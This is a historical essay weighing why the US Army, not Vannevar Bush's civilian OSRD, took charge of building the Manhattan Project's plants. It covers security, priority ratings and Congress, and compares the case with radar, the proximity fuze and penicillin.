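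The reviewers had set the plant's capacity at 1 kilogram of uranium-235 a day. The committee now estimated that an efficient bomb would need 25 kilograms, so the plant would produce enough for one bomb every 25 days. If a bomb had needed only the 5 to 10 kilograms assumed in June, a plant between one-fifth and two-fifths of that size would have made bombs at the same rate. The committee gave two reasons the program had become more expensive: each bomb was now expected to need more uranium-235, and the program still had three methods, though in June the committee had hoped to narrow them to one, or at most two, within six months.

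The normal next step was a pilot plant, and the committee had one under construction, with ten stages, due for completion in mid-1943. But it planned to start designing and building the full-scale plant, which would have 4,600 units, before the pilot plant was finished. In mid-December it was still arranging to hire a firm to develop the process and looking for a company to operate the finished plant.

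The most important part of the diffusion plant, the barrier, did not exist yet. It had to resist corrosion and contain millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Nickel was the leading candidate, but Gosling reports serious doubt in November about whether enough reliable nickel barrier could be ready by the end of the war. On November 14 the S-1 Executive Committee ranked the diffusion plant below both the first pile and the electromagnetic plant. Reviewers led by Warren Lewis of MIT then visited the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley over about two weeks and moved diffusion to first place. They thought it had the best overall chance of success and would make the material most likely to explode.

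Diffusion was also a poor fit for the OSRD's usual practice of paying for a few months' work and renewing the contract if it went well. Conant pointed out that the plant could not supply any enriched uranium until all of it was running. The government would have to spend $150 million before it got any. The electromagnetic method gave small samples early, which is why Conant defended it against the reviewers' doubts.

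Even so, the committee saw only a "good chance" of producing one bomb a month before or during the first half of 1945, and only if the project got the highest priorities for materials. Roosevelt authorized the plant on December 28. According to Gosling, engineers had to freeze designs for three unproven processes while research continued, knowing that later findings would force changes, and the plants shut down repeatedly during trial runs.

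The plutonium plant was a similar gamble. Fermi's pile had proved that a chain reaction was possible, but by Gross and Sampat's account it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. The committee proposed to spend $100 million on piles that would make that much in about a month. DuPont, which was to build them, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

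### Could a civilian agency have built them?

None of this proves that the builder had to be the Army. Private companies did most of the design and construction, and a civilian agency could have hired the same companies. A lack of legal powers was not a permanent obstacle either, since by August 1942 Roosevelt had given the OSRD the armed services' contracting powers with a single signature. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes the OSRD as "empowered to engage in large engineering projects" from the start, though the wording of the order is narrower.

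The federal government also had civilians who knew how to build. In its 1942 report, quoted in Taylor's *The New Deal Goes to War*, the Federal Works Agency said it had brought more than ten years' experience of large public works to the war. Another civilian body, the Defense Plant Corporation, helped pay for penicillin factories. In 1947 the Army handed the bomb plants over to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so a civilian agency could own and run them.

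For a short time the OSRD had its own plan for building the full-size plants, which were among the Planning Board's duties. Warren Lewis, a member of the board, in late 1942 led the review that settled the Army's building program, so the District relied on some of the same expertise. But within days of creating the board, Bush proposed to the policy group that the Army build the plants, and Smyth's account of the meeting mentions no other candidate. There is no sign that Bush asked for the powers to build the plants himself, and his views on mixing research with procurement suggest he would have refused such powers.

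Some of the scientists did want to keep the plants. Compton's group in Chicago was disappointed to learn in the autumn of 1942 that a private firm would build and operate the production piles. Their complaint was about industry, though. Groves turned to DuPont because a university laboratory had no experience of running a factory, and a civilian construction agency would have turned to a similar company for the same reason.

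The best argument against a civilian builder in 1942 is the time it would have taken to set one up. A new agency, or an enlarged OSRD, would have had to recruit managers and builders when most were already doing war work, and Conant believed that a delay of three months could matter. The Army already had the organization and the money. But the Army's own first three months were slow, and the project sped up only after Groves replaced Marshall as its head, which weakens the argument. A capable civilian with the same authority might have done as well, but he would have started without a construction budget to borrow from.

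So the need to build the plants explains why the OSRD's way of working had to end, but only partly explains why the Army replaced it. According to Gosling, the need for security suggested giving the project to one of the armed forces, and the Corps' construction experience made it the logical choice among them.

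## Did the project need the Army to keep it secret?

Gosling gives security as a reason for choosing one of the armed forces, and so does the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. It says the project's leaders turned to the Army in early 1942 partly because they were convinced that no other organization could enforce secrecy so well in wartime. They feared that Germany would speed up its own work, or send spies and saboteurs, if it learned what the Allies were doing. They also wanted the first bomb to come as a surprise.

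The Center's history was written after the events. It probably follows the security chapter in the official Army history by the Office of the Chief of Military History, since its section headings match that chapter's. It quotes nothing from 1942 in which Bush or Conant gives this reason, and Bush's proposals tied the handover to construction. But some evidence from the time suggests that secrecy mattered, including Roosevelt's condition of "absolute secrecy" and a request Conant made to the War Department in February 1942, four months before the Army took charge of any part of the project.

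### The rules the OSRD already had

In 1939 refugee physicists asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on fission, at first without success. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to hold back sensitive papers. When Bush took over the uranium committee that June, he blocked further publication on uranium. Gosling notes that Bush also barred foreign-born scientists from the committee.

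The NDRC expected to work mainly for the Army and Navy, so it adopted security rules like theirs. Its committees had to classify sensitive material, get a clearance for every employee and strictly compartmentalize information, telling people only what they needed for their own jobs. The OSRD kept these rules and added others for staff, documents and plant protection, so its written rules already covered most of what the Army's did.

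Enforcement was weaker and depended on other agencies. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the three program chiefs, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overrode the refusal. According to the historian Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush replied that press speculation about uranium had already made the project less secret than he would have liked, so it might be safer to bring in a doubtful scientist, under oath and observation, than to leave him outside and free to talk. If a weapon ever came close, Bush wrote, it would be wise to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

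The FBI was responsible for catching spies outside the armed forces and their contractors. Lansdale, the lawyer who later ran the project's security, writes in his memoir *Military Service* (1987) that nobody had told the FBI the project existed.

### Two weeks at Berkeley

John Lansdale was a captain in Army intelligence when Conant asked for help in February 1942. Conant worried that scientists were talking too freely, especially at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley. Lansdale went there in civilian clothes, with a guest card for the faculty club and a cover story that he was doing some research before volunteering for the war.

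The morning after he arrived, Lansdale walked through two open gates with signs forbidding visitors. He spent two hours at the building site of Lawrence's new cyclotron, a machine that accelerates atomic particles. The construction superintendent told him that the machine would help to make a "new explosive," and a law professor who knew Lawrence confirmed it after lunch. Blueprints lay on a bench, and Lansdale concluded that he could have stolen them. Over the next week, researchers at the club explained why uranium-235 was so hard to separate, and one said that a pound of it could lift every building in San Francisco half a mile into the air. Only the laboratory's administrator was guarded with him.

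Lansdale wrote this account 45 years later, but from a diary he had kept at the time. The account suggests that the OSRD's rules had little effect on a university campus. Conant responded by having Lansdale go back in uniform and read the diary aloud to the staff, which gave Conant the Army's help without transferring the project to it.

The Center thinks the OSRD's system was good enough until the spring of 1942, when the program began to sign contracts with many industrial firms and to plan plants that would employ tens of thousands of people. On its account, these steps toward a bomb made the project harder to keep secret, because every new contractor added employees to clear and documents to track.

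### What the Army added

The Army started slowly on security. The Center says that Colonel Marshall formed a security section soon after June 1942 and that Army intelligence assigned Lansdale to deal with spies. Lansdale remembered no contact with the project between May and late September, when Groves came to see him at the Pentagon. If he was right, the Army ran its part of the project for three months without help from the one intelligence officer who already knew about it.

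Groves wanted to use the Army's existing investigators without telling most of the Army why. Lansdale visited each of the Army's regional commands in the United States, carrying a letter from General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence. In each command he chose an officer to report directly to him instead of to the commanding general. Before long he had several hundred officers and agents. They checked the backgrounds of people who needed secret information, followed suspects, and rewired telephones to work as hidden microphones. He also set up a channel to the FBI.

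The District created its own intelligence section in February 1943 and eventually had eleven branch offices, from New York to Pasadena. At the end of 1943 the War Department decided to break up its central files on individuals and leave the records to the regional commands. Groves and Lansdale considered those files essential, so they moved Lansdale's organization into the District, starting with 25 officers and 137 enlisted men. Agents posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers to watch suspects.

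The OSRD had applied compartmentalization mainly to research. The Army extended it to the factories, splitting up blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole from one part and requiring suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were producing.

Press censorship was a civilian idea. District staff had been checking newspapers for leaks, but they found them only after publication. In February 1943 Bush suggested using the voluntary code under which editors already kept war secrets. Strong and Groves feared this would do more harm than good, and gave in reluctantly when the Office of Censorship insisted. On June 28 the office asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. A few stories still appeared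 that autumn. One, in several Tennessee newspapers, mentioned secret work there on a weapon that might end the war, and the office had it withdrawn before it spread far.

The Army could also close off whole sites. Wellerstein attributes the isolation of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, to a fear that universities were impossible to control. Lansdale's visit to Berkeley could only have encouraged that fear. The Army fenced the laboratory, censored its mail and kept it out of the newspapers. It could not keep the Washington State site out of the newspapers, because buying the land had displaced many people and led to court cases. The censors advised that total silence would attract more attention, so the Army let local papers print some news.

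### Hiding the money from Congress

Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, writes that Bush did not want to ask Congress for large sums, for reasons of "security and expedience," and went to the Corps of Engineers because its enormous wartime budget could hide the project. This is plausible, since the Military Policy Committee's cost estimate of December 1942 was about ten times the OSRD's entire budget for the previous fiscal year, too much to hide within the OSRD.

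It is harder to tell how much of the motive was security. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably could not have stopped the project by learning about it, but Congress could have cut the funding or forced a public debate. Not telling Congress protected the project from American voters and politicians as well as from the enemy.

The concealment lasted as long as the Army could pay for the project with money that Congress had already given it. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and General Marshall to inform the congressional leaders. They briefed three House leaders on February 18 and four senators in June. All seven promised to help, and the House leaders agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

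Other members heard rumors. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote to Stimson that he had heard about a plan for "breaking down the atom." He threatened to oppose the project's funding and make the rumors public. Stimson and another member of the committee talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some of the project's sites. In May he and four colleagues toured the Tennessee plants and came back in favor of the budget.

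### Who got through

The Manhattan District's history records more than 1,500 investigations of leaks, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

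The investigators never confirmed any sabotage by enemy agents, and found no German or Japanese spies. The Army can't take full credit for this, because Germany may hardly have tried. Germany's atomic program turned out to be small, and Lansdale found that it had never built a working pile. Still, the bomb came as a complete surprise to captured German scientists. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg didn't believe it, and Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said that if it was true the Americans had been "very clever in keeping it secret."

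The Soviet Union, an ally, did much better. By early 1943 it was getting information from Berkeley through members of the American Communist Party. Lansdale's agents recorded a young physicist, Joseph Weinberg, agreeing to report on the work to a party official. Lansdale believed the evidence was good enough to send the guilty to prison, but a trial would have revealed too many secrets, so he had several suspects drafted and sent to isolated posts instead. In Chicago, a Soviet engineer collected a lot of technical information from employees of Compton's laboratory before the FBI learned of him in April 1944.

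The Center judges that the most useful information came from Los Alamos, the most closely guarded laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, passed on a substantial part of what the Soviets learned about the bomb. David Greenglass, who also stole information there, was an Army sergeant. The Army found spies at Berkeley, where a year earlier anyone could walk in. But the project's investigators knew nothing about either leak at Los Alamos until after the war, even though the Army had built the laboratory partly to keep spies out.

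### Clearing Oppenheimer

Groves chose J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos although Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from the OSRD. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes in the 1930s, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. According to Goldberg, the heads of the other laboratories also objected because he had no experience of running anything or of experimental physics.

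On June 29, 1943, Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating Soviet espionage on the West Coast, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. His report, as the Center quotes it, set out three options and recommended keeping Oppenheimer in place after a stern warning, with two bodyguards who would also watch him. Lansdale, however, remembered it as a strong recommendation against clearing him. After questioning Oppenheimer at length and talking to his wife, Lansdale decided that Oppenheimer was loyal and would let nothing endanger his place in history. Lansdale admitted that he would normally have refused clearance to anyone with such a record. In July Groves ordered the clearance "without delay," regardless of what was in the files, because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project."

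Groves later explained that speed came before everything else, including security. Bush had made much the same choice about Compton when the project was still civilian. Both men could put speed first because they were responsible for getting a bomb as well as for keeping it secret. Groves told the Secretary of War in 1947 that no agency with only a security mission would have approved Oppenheimer. If he was right, the Army's stricter system might have excluded the project's laboratory director had anyone but Groves been in charge.

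### Did compartmentalization slow the work?

Leo Szilard, one of the refugee physicists who first pressed for government action on uranium, thought compartmentalization had slowed the project. He told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had the bomb material eighteen months earlier. He said people had failed to realize that uranium-235 might be produced in sufficient quantity because the facts they needed were in different compartments. He also thought the policy didn't work, since important matters leaked anyway. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back."

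People closer to the leadership made narrower complaints. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more senior scientists should be exempt from the restrictions. In June 1943 he, Groves and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other, and on who could pass on the information and how. Groves's scientific adviser worried that the terms were too strict. Some British scientists thought the existing restrictions made efficient work impossible. They also found that the Americans used the policy as an excuse for telling them less.

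Groves said people should know what they needed for their job "and nothing else." He said this made them more efficient by keeping them out of other people's problems, and that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical parts of the project.

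Neither side measured the effect, and Szilard's figure is a guess about something that never happened. His example also doesn't support a criticism of the Army. Bush and Conant accepted in the autumn of 1941 that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible, so the failure he described must have happened mostly under the civilian committees. Bush's review committee, for instance, had reached its conclusions without seeing the British report. Szilard may well have been right that secrecy delayed the work, but civilians imposed that secrecy.

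One point in Groves's favor, which his critics didn't yet know, is that the Soviets got the most information from Los Alamos, the laboratory where people could talk relatively freely. Oppenheimer's rules there were a compromise between the open discussion that most scientists wanted and Groves's approach. Stricter rules would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, because Fuchs would still have known his own part of the work.

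The physicist James Franck probably came closest to a fair verdict. In September 1945 he conceded that the Army officers had been unrelenting and "had to be," but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

### Secrecy without the plants

If the project had needed only laboratories, the OSRD would have had to fix security at Berkeley, but it could have borrowed the people to do it. Lansdale worked for Conant before the transfer, and for more than a year after it his investigators belonged to Army intelligence, outside the Manhattan District. The Army could have lent the same service to a project that Bush still ran. The FBI could also have helped. Lansdale despised its habit of sending out unsorted rumors, but he was a rival. The FBI did find out about the Soviet engineer in Chicago, though only after he had passed information to the Soviet consulate in New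 York.

The OSRD kept other highly secret work, such as the proximity fuze, under its own contracts. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, writes that universities carried out their war research with great success "under tight security." Security was laxer than that in at least one place, Berkeley, but carelessness there led to a lecture rather than a change of management.

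Much of what the Army had to hide existed only because of the plants. Without them there would have been no displaced farmers going to court, no towns full of new workers and no $600 million to explain to Congress. The bomb laboratory would still have needed a closed site, but fencing and guarding a few buildings would not have required an Army district.

Once the project needed plants, secrecy became a good argument for choosing the Army over a civilian builder. The Army already had investigators, guards and rules for its contractors' factories, and it could pay for the first year and a half without telling Congress what it was buying. A civilian construction agency could have hired the same engineers and asked the FBI to watch them, but it would probably have had to ask Congress for the money and explain why.

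## Did Army control win the project priority?

In 1942, American factories had more war orders than they could fill, so a builder with a poor priority rating could have cash and a signed contract and still wait months for pumps. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, from 1965, Conant recalled that the bomb project "really all turned on" getting top priority.

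The Army's first priority rating for the project was ordinary, and the project got a better one only after Groves replaced Marshall. This weakens the case that the project was transferred because only the Army could win it high priority.

### How the government ranked orders

In June 1940 Congress let the President put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. According to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a history of the wartime agencies, a second law in May 1941 extended this to other orders that helped defense and to subcontracts. It also let him divide scarce materials among users. (The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives Presidents a similar power, which could now apply to AI chips.)

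From January 1942 the War Production Board (WPB), a civilian agency under Donald Nelson, ran the priority system. A rating was a code on a purchase order, and a manufacturer had to accept a rated order and schedule it according to its grade (Manhattan District 1947). The Army and Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated buying for the two services, assigned most of the ratings that concerned the bomb project.

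The District's priority ratings were, from lowest to highest, AA-3, AA-2X, AA-1 and AAA. In 1942 AA-3 was the usual rating for war construction. It was enough at a factory with spare capacity, but not at one full of AA-1 work. Early in 1943 the District wanted about $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but over 80 percent of the orders at the five plants concerned already had AA-1 ratings, so the company couldn't schedule an AA-3 order. An AAA order went ahead of all the others, which delayed other customers' orders.

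### Why the bomb had to wait

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserved the AA-1 and AA-2 priority ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, synthetic rubber and high-octane gasoline, and barred construction projects from using them. The uranium plants needed many of the same things, including steel, copper, valves and machine tools. Unlike landing craft, the bomb was still unproven, and secrecy kept the project's leaders from making their case to most of the officials who handled materials.

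Bush and Conant had also asked for little. In their June report they requested the highest priority only for the plants that showed the most promise once the designs were far enough along, and that would take the least from other urgent programs. The other plants would get a rating after someone had compared their needs with everyone else's. There was no front-runner yet, so the request for the highest priority did not apply to any plant.

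The Munitions Board agreed to an AA-3 rating by word of mouth around July 13 and confirmed it in writing on July 23. Marshall then tried to get materials from Lucius Clay, an old friend who handled them for Somervell's supply organization. Marshall said in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Clay wanted the metal for ration cans, doubted that the bomb would work, and told him he would get the materials only "over my dead body." Marshall could, however, take airplane seats from other passengers, and he once displaced a woman with two children to fly his secretary to Tennessee.

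Clay's refusal is the clearest evidence that Army control alone did not win the project priority. Clay was an Army officer, and he turned down Marshall, an Army colonel with orders from the Chief of Staff's circle. Conant thought Styer brought in Groves because Marshall had failed to get priorities, but he advised the interviewer to check this with Groves.

### The letter to Nelson

Groves took charge on September 17. Two days later, a letter from Nelson gave him permission to put an AAA rating on individual orders. Gosling's chapter *Reorganization of the Manhattan Engineer District* credits him with a higher priority rating within those two days, but the project's own rating did not change for another six months.

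Groves wrote the letter himself, as if from Nelson to him, and took it to Nelson to sign. According to Seidel, Nelson refused, then gave in when Groves said he would have to tell the President that the project must be cancelled. The story of the threat probably comes from Groves, who enjoyed such stories, but Marshall also remembered that Groves had drafted the letter and got Nelson to sign it.

In the letter, Nelson said he was "in full accord" with letting the District Engineer assign AAA, or a lower rating if that was enough, to items that could not otherwise arrive in time. The Army's supply command put this into effect on September 26. The District Engineer was still Marshall, whom Clay had turned away. On paper, he could now issue the highest rating in the system, although his rank and job had not changed. In practice, the District left the decisions to Allan Johnson, the officer who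 ran its liaison office in Washington.

The permission excluded AA-1 and AA-2 ratings because of the Joint Chiefs' rule. The District had to justify each AAA rating in writing within 24 hours, and the supply command warned it not to delay landing craft or aircraft unnecessarily. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had headed the Munitions Board, also warned Groves against misusing AAA. Conant wrote to Bush that October that the priority was "not as sweet as we had imagined."

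As a result, the District could rate an order AA-3 or AAA but nothing in between. In February 1943 Groves complained that he had to use AAA where AA-1 would have done, as with much of the General Electric order. He expected at least $20 million of similar orders in the next few months. Five days later the supply command let the District issue AA-1 and AA-2X as well. This also helped the project's rivals, because AA-1 orders disrupted their production less than AAA orders did.

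### Why the ordinary rating stayed ordinary

| Date | Rating | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 1942 | AA-3 | All the project's orders |
| September 26, 1942 | AAA | Individual items that would otherwise come too late |
| February 12, 1943 | AA-1 and AA-2X | Individual items, on similar terms |
| March 22, 1943 | AA-2X | All the project's orders |
| July 1, 1944 | AA-1 | All the project's construction materials and equipment |

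Thousands of suppliers would have learned from a blanket AAA rating that the Manhattan District was the country's most important customer. With AA-3, it looked like any other war construction job. The project's basic rating rose two grades in 1943 and 1944, but the Manhattan District records that other construction projects got the same increases at the time. The project therefore did not move ahead of other builders.

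The District used AAA ratings for a small part of its buying. Through March 1946 these purchases totaled a little over $77 million, about 3.5 percent of the project's cost, which also included wages and land. But in the five months starting in October 1944, the District had 41 percent of all AAA ratings by value, more than the Navy and all the other non-Army claimants combined.

Ratings also became less useful as the war went on. In February 1943 the WPB began to freeze the production schedules of some critical items, and a higher rating could not get an order into a frozen schedule. That required a directive, in which the WPB told a particular factory what to make first. No other war program got as many directives as the District. In the summer of 1944 Allis-Chalmers fell behind on pumps for the gaseous diffusion plant, so the WPB directed it to move about 300 machinists from its main works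 to the plant that made the pumps.

So much special treatment caused problems. Thordarson Electric in Chicago had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project, and each contractor insisted that its job was the most important in the war, so the company could no longer use the ratings to decide where to start. The District's contractors also knew they could get almost anything, so they ordered late, and the WPB and the Army's supply command kept complaining about the damage to other programs.

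Secrecy also caused problems. During a natural gas shortage in the winter of 1944–45, the WPB ranked factories by importance to decide which would lose their supply first. It ranked several of the District's suppliers too low because it did not know what they were making, and the District had to get the rankings changed. A year earlier, publicity for landing craft and high-octane gasoline had begun to slow the project. In January 1944, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had to remind Nelson that the project came before everything else and that Nelson had agreed to this in September 1942.

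### Silver instead of copper

The electromagnetic plant in Tennessee needed coils for its huge magnets. The coils would normally have been made of copper, but copper was also going into artillery shells. An AAA rating could have diverted copper from the shell program but could not have increased the total supply.

Marshall heard that silver would work in place of copper. He telephoned Gus Klein of Stone and Webster and asked him to compare the two metals as conductors, ignoring cost. Silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the Treasury had a great deal of it in vaults at West Point. Marshall remembered sending Johnson to the Treasury to get it, which fits the District's record that its Washington office handled the negotiations.

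The first estimate was about 6,000 tons of silver, but as the plant grew, the total reached about 14,700 tons. That was worth some $250 million, half of what Conant had expected the whole production program to cost. The Treasury lent the silver after the War Department promised to guard it, and the District had to account for all of it. A plant in New Jersey drew the silver into long strips, Allis-Chalmers wound the strips onto the magnets near Milwaukee, and the magnets went to Tennessee by rail.

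A few other war plants had already borrowed small amounts of silver, so the Treasury did not lend only to the Army. The War Department's promise to guard the metal must have made so large a loan easier, but Treasury officials made the decision, and it did not depend on a priority rating.

The District avoided the queue for machine tools in a similar way. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed seventy, and manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. Johnson's office learned that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster factory on Long Island. It posted an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the tools, had Army trucks waiting, and got all seventy. Over the whole project the District acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones.

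### Could Bush have got the same?

Nelson was a civilian, and the law did not bar him from helping a civilian agency. The 1941 law covered orders from outside the Army and Navy, and the Munitions Board also rated contracts for other agencies. Pauling's small job for the OSRD had a priority certificate.

Groves got his letter by threatening to go to the President. Bush could have made that threat more convincingly, because he dealt with the White House for the project. Bush also talked to Harry Hopkins, the President's closest aide, according to Groves's interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In December 1942 the Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired, asked Roosevelt for the "highest priorities" on materials, equipment and personnel, according to the report at the National Security Archive. Roosevelt approved the program that month.

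Groves doubted that a promise from Roosevelt was worth much by itself. Elsewhere in the interview he said the President "listened to everybody" and would agree separately with two men who wanted opposite things. If Bush had got a promise, Somervell or an admiral might have got a conflicting one the next day. Someone also had to carry out the promise in thousands of separate cases, and the District had the staff to do it. Besides Johnson's office, which had its own room next to the WPB's special ratings staff, the District had priorities officers in seventeen areas at various times, and it put people inside factories for months. The OSRD had nothing like this, though Bush could have hired expediters if he had wanted to run factories.

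So Bush could probably have got Nelson's signature, but using it would have been harder from outside the War Department, because the Army and Navy were the customers for the landing craft, aircraft and shells that the bomb was delaying. When Patterson told Nelson that the bomb came first, he was putting it ahead of his own department's orders. He had done the same in July 1943 when, with the agreement of Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, he asked for first claim on labor for the two main construction sites. Bush could have claimed that the bomb was worth a delay in landing craft, but the services that needed them could have disputed it.

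## Why were radar, the proximity fuze and penicillin handled differently?

The Army took over the OSRD's uranium research in 1943 but left the agency's other large programs alone, although some were just as urgent and secret. Radar, the proximity fuze and penicillin are the best comparisons because all three went from the laboratory to mass production during the war. If size, secrecy or the need for priority had been enough to move a program to the Army, at least one of these should have moved too.

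### Radar

Radar detects ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. Physicists understood the principle before the war, but equipment for very short waves was still too primitive for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which generates strong waves of this kind, and the NDRC set up a laboratory at MIT to build radar around it. The NDRC named it the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose. Work began on November 10 with about 20 scientists, and the contract followed on February 5, 1941, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

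By January the staff were testing sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked them for experimental sets for its planes. The laboratory kept making small batches when the services needed them in a hurry, but companies made most of the equipment. At first the staff expected to give a manufacturer a rough working model and leave the rest to its engineers. Gross and Sampat explain that this didn't work because very few companies had the facilities or experience to make radar, and those few were already busy with war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors also needed specifications and test equipment.

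The companies therefore sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare the drawings. Prototypes, tests and finally a production line followed. People from the company, the laboratory and the Army or Navy met often to settle the design, the schedule and the choice of subcontractors. Radio and electrical companies could learn from a set that already worked, even though there was no ready-made radar industry.

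By 1945 the Army and Navy had bought more than $3 billion of radar and another $300 million of jamming equipment, while the Manhattan District cost $2.2 billion. Radar was also the larger research program when the Army took over the bomb project. The OSRD had spent $28 million on radar through April 1943, while its fission contracts were worth $19 million by Gross and Sampat's count. The OSRD kept its radar contract with MIT until December 31, 1945, and then passed the completed projects to the Army and Navy.

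So total cost doesn't explain why uranium moved. But the two totals measure different kinds of spending. The laboratory helped develop more than 100 radar systems, and the services could order one without committing to the others. Each order bought sets they could use on delivery, whereas the gaseous diffusion plant, at about $150 million, was of no use until it was finished. The radar comparison therefore doesn't rule out that the size of a single commitment mattered.

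### The proximity fuze

An ordinary anti-aircraft shell exploded either when it hit the plane or after a preset time, which the gunner had to estimate. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the nose of the shell. It sent out radio waves, and the waves reflected by an aircraft grew stronger as the shell approached. At about 70 feet they were strong enough to set off the shell. The fuze's parts had to survive being fired from a gun, which subjected them to 20,000 times the force of gravity.

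Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution, led the proximity fuze work from August 1940. In March 1942 the work outgrew the Institution's buildings, and the OSRD gave the contract to Johns Hopkins University, which opened the Applied Physics Laboratory in a converted garage in Silver Spring, Maryland. Tuve's group then reported directly to Bush, and Navy Commander William Parsons became Bush's special assistant for the fuze.

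The Navy paid to produce the proximity fuze and authorized full-scale manufacture late in 1941, when just over half the test fuzes worked. Allard's *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* puts the Navy's first production contract at $85 million. But Tuve's laboratory kept control of the design and tested what the factories made. Between 1940 and 1942 it set five companies to work on radio tubes tough enough to be fired in a shell. One spent two years and a lot of money on pilot lines and never got beyond laboratory quantities. Another never made more than 4,000 tubes a day, while the main supplier was making 260,000 a day by September 1944.

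Bush and Conant also backed several uranium methods at once, but a failed method could have wasted a whole plant, rather than only the pilot line the government lost when a tube design failed.

*APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from the laboratory's own journal, reports that 22,073,481 fuzes were made by August 14, 1945. Five assembly plants drew on more than 2,000 suppliers. The history also says that about a million people helped develop, make or use the fuze, and calls it one of the best-kept secrets of the war.

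The proximity fuze is evidence that secrecy did not require Army control. The enemy needed only one unexploded shell to start copying the fuze or working out how to jam it, so the Combined Chiefs of Staff kept it away from places where a dud might fall on land. The Navy used it first in the South Pacific, where the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese plane on January 5, 1943. Workers knew only what they needed to make their own parts. Gibson (1976) writes in *Reflections on the Origin and Early History of the Applied Physics Laboratory* that the fuze took the Germans completely by surprise in the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944.

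The armed forces helped to keep the fuze secret by deciding where to fire the shells. But a university ran the central laboratory under an OSRD contract for most of the war, and ordinary companies made the parts. Unlike the bomb, the fuze needed no new towns, so there was less for outsiders to notice.

### When and why the fuze contract moved

The fuze contract eventually left the OSRD. Bush had worried for some time about how deeply the laboratory was involved in the Navy's production contracts, because he thought production lay outside the OSRD's charter. In May 1943, the month the Army took over the uranium contracts, there was a proposal either to take the laboratory out of production or to put it directly under the Navy. Tuve and his colleagues disliked both ideas, arguing that development wasn't finished until the fuze worked as well as it could in combat, so they had to control how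 the factories made it. In November the Navy itself asked Bush to leave the contract alone.

The Navy had reason to be content, since one of its captains had asked for such a fuze in August 1940 and the Navy gave the project its highest priority. In a 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, Bush claimed the fuze "would not have arrived through conventional channels," because officers were too busy in wartime to think deeply about technical matters and temporary staff could take more chances. Bush was defending his own agency, and the captain's request shows that the idea had supporters inside the Navy. But the Navy left a successful laboratory with the OSRD for another year, which supports his view that the arrangement worked.

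The contract finally passed to the Navy on December 1, 1944. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy and Applied Physics Laboratory* (1964) connects the transfer with the laboratory's proposal for a supersonic missile guided by radar, made when faster aircraft were making fuzed shells less effective. Letters quoted by Berl, in *In Defense of Freedom*, suggest another reason. On October 20, D. Luke Hopkins, who managed the contract for the university, told his fellow trustees that Bush planned to start closing the OSRD soon after Germany's defeat. The Navy had been negotiating for several weeks to keep the laboratory going at least until the end of the war with Japan.

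The Navy did not authorize the missile research until late November. Tuve had written to Bush about missiles in July, so people were probably thinking about the missile during the negotiations. But a new contract was necessary because the OSRD was due to close.

Very little else changed. The terms were close to those of the OSRD contract, the university kept the technical direction, and Tuve remained in charge. The Navy's representative, who had worked under Bush, now did the same job from the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. By then the laboratory had finished most of the technical work on the fuze. The uranium research, by contrast, moved to the Army while the main questions were still open, and the Army appointed an officer to direct it.

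### Penicillin

In 1929 the physician Alexander Fleming reported that a mold stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later a team at Oxford purified the substance responsible, penicillin, but British companies could not spare the capacity to make enough of it for tests on people. One of the team's leaders, Howard Florey, came to the United States in 1941 to ask for help. A. N. Richards, who chaired the OSRD's medical committee, promised to do what he could.

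Companies could produce penicillin by growing the mold and extracting the drug, or chemists could work out the molecule's structure and make it artificially. The second method was a research problem, and the committee gave contracts for it to companies and universities. Some of the companies were already working on it, so their contracts provided no money and mainly let them share information and license patents.

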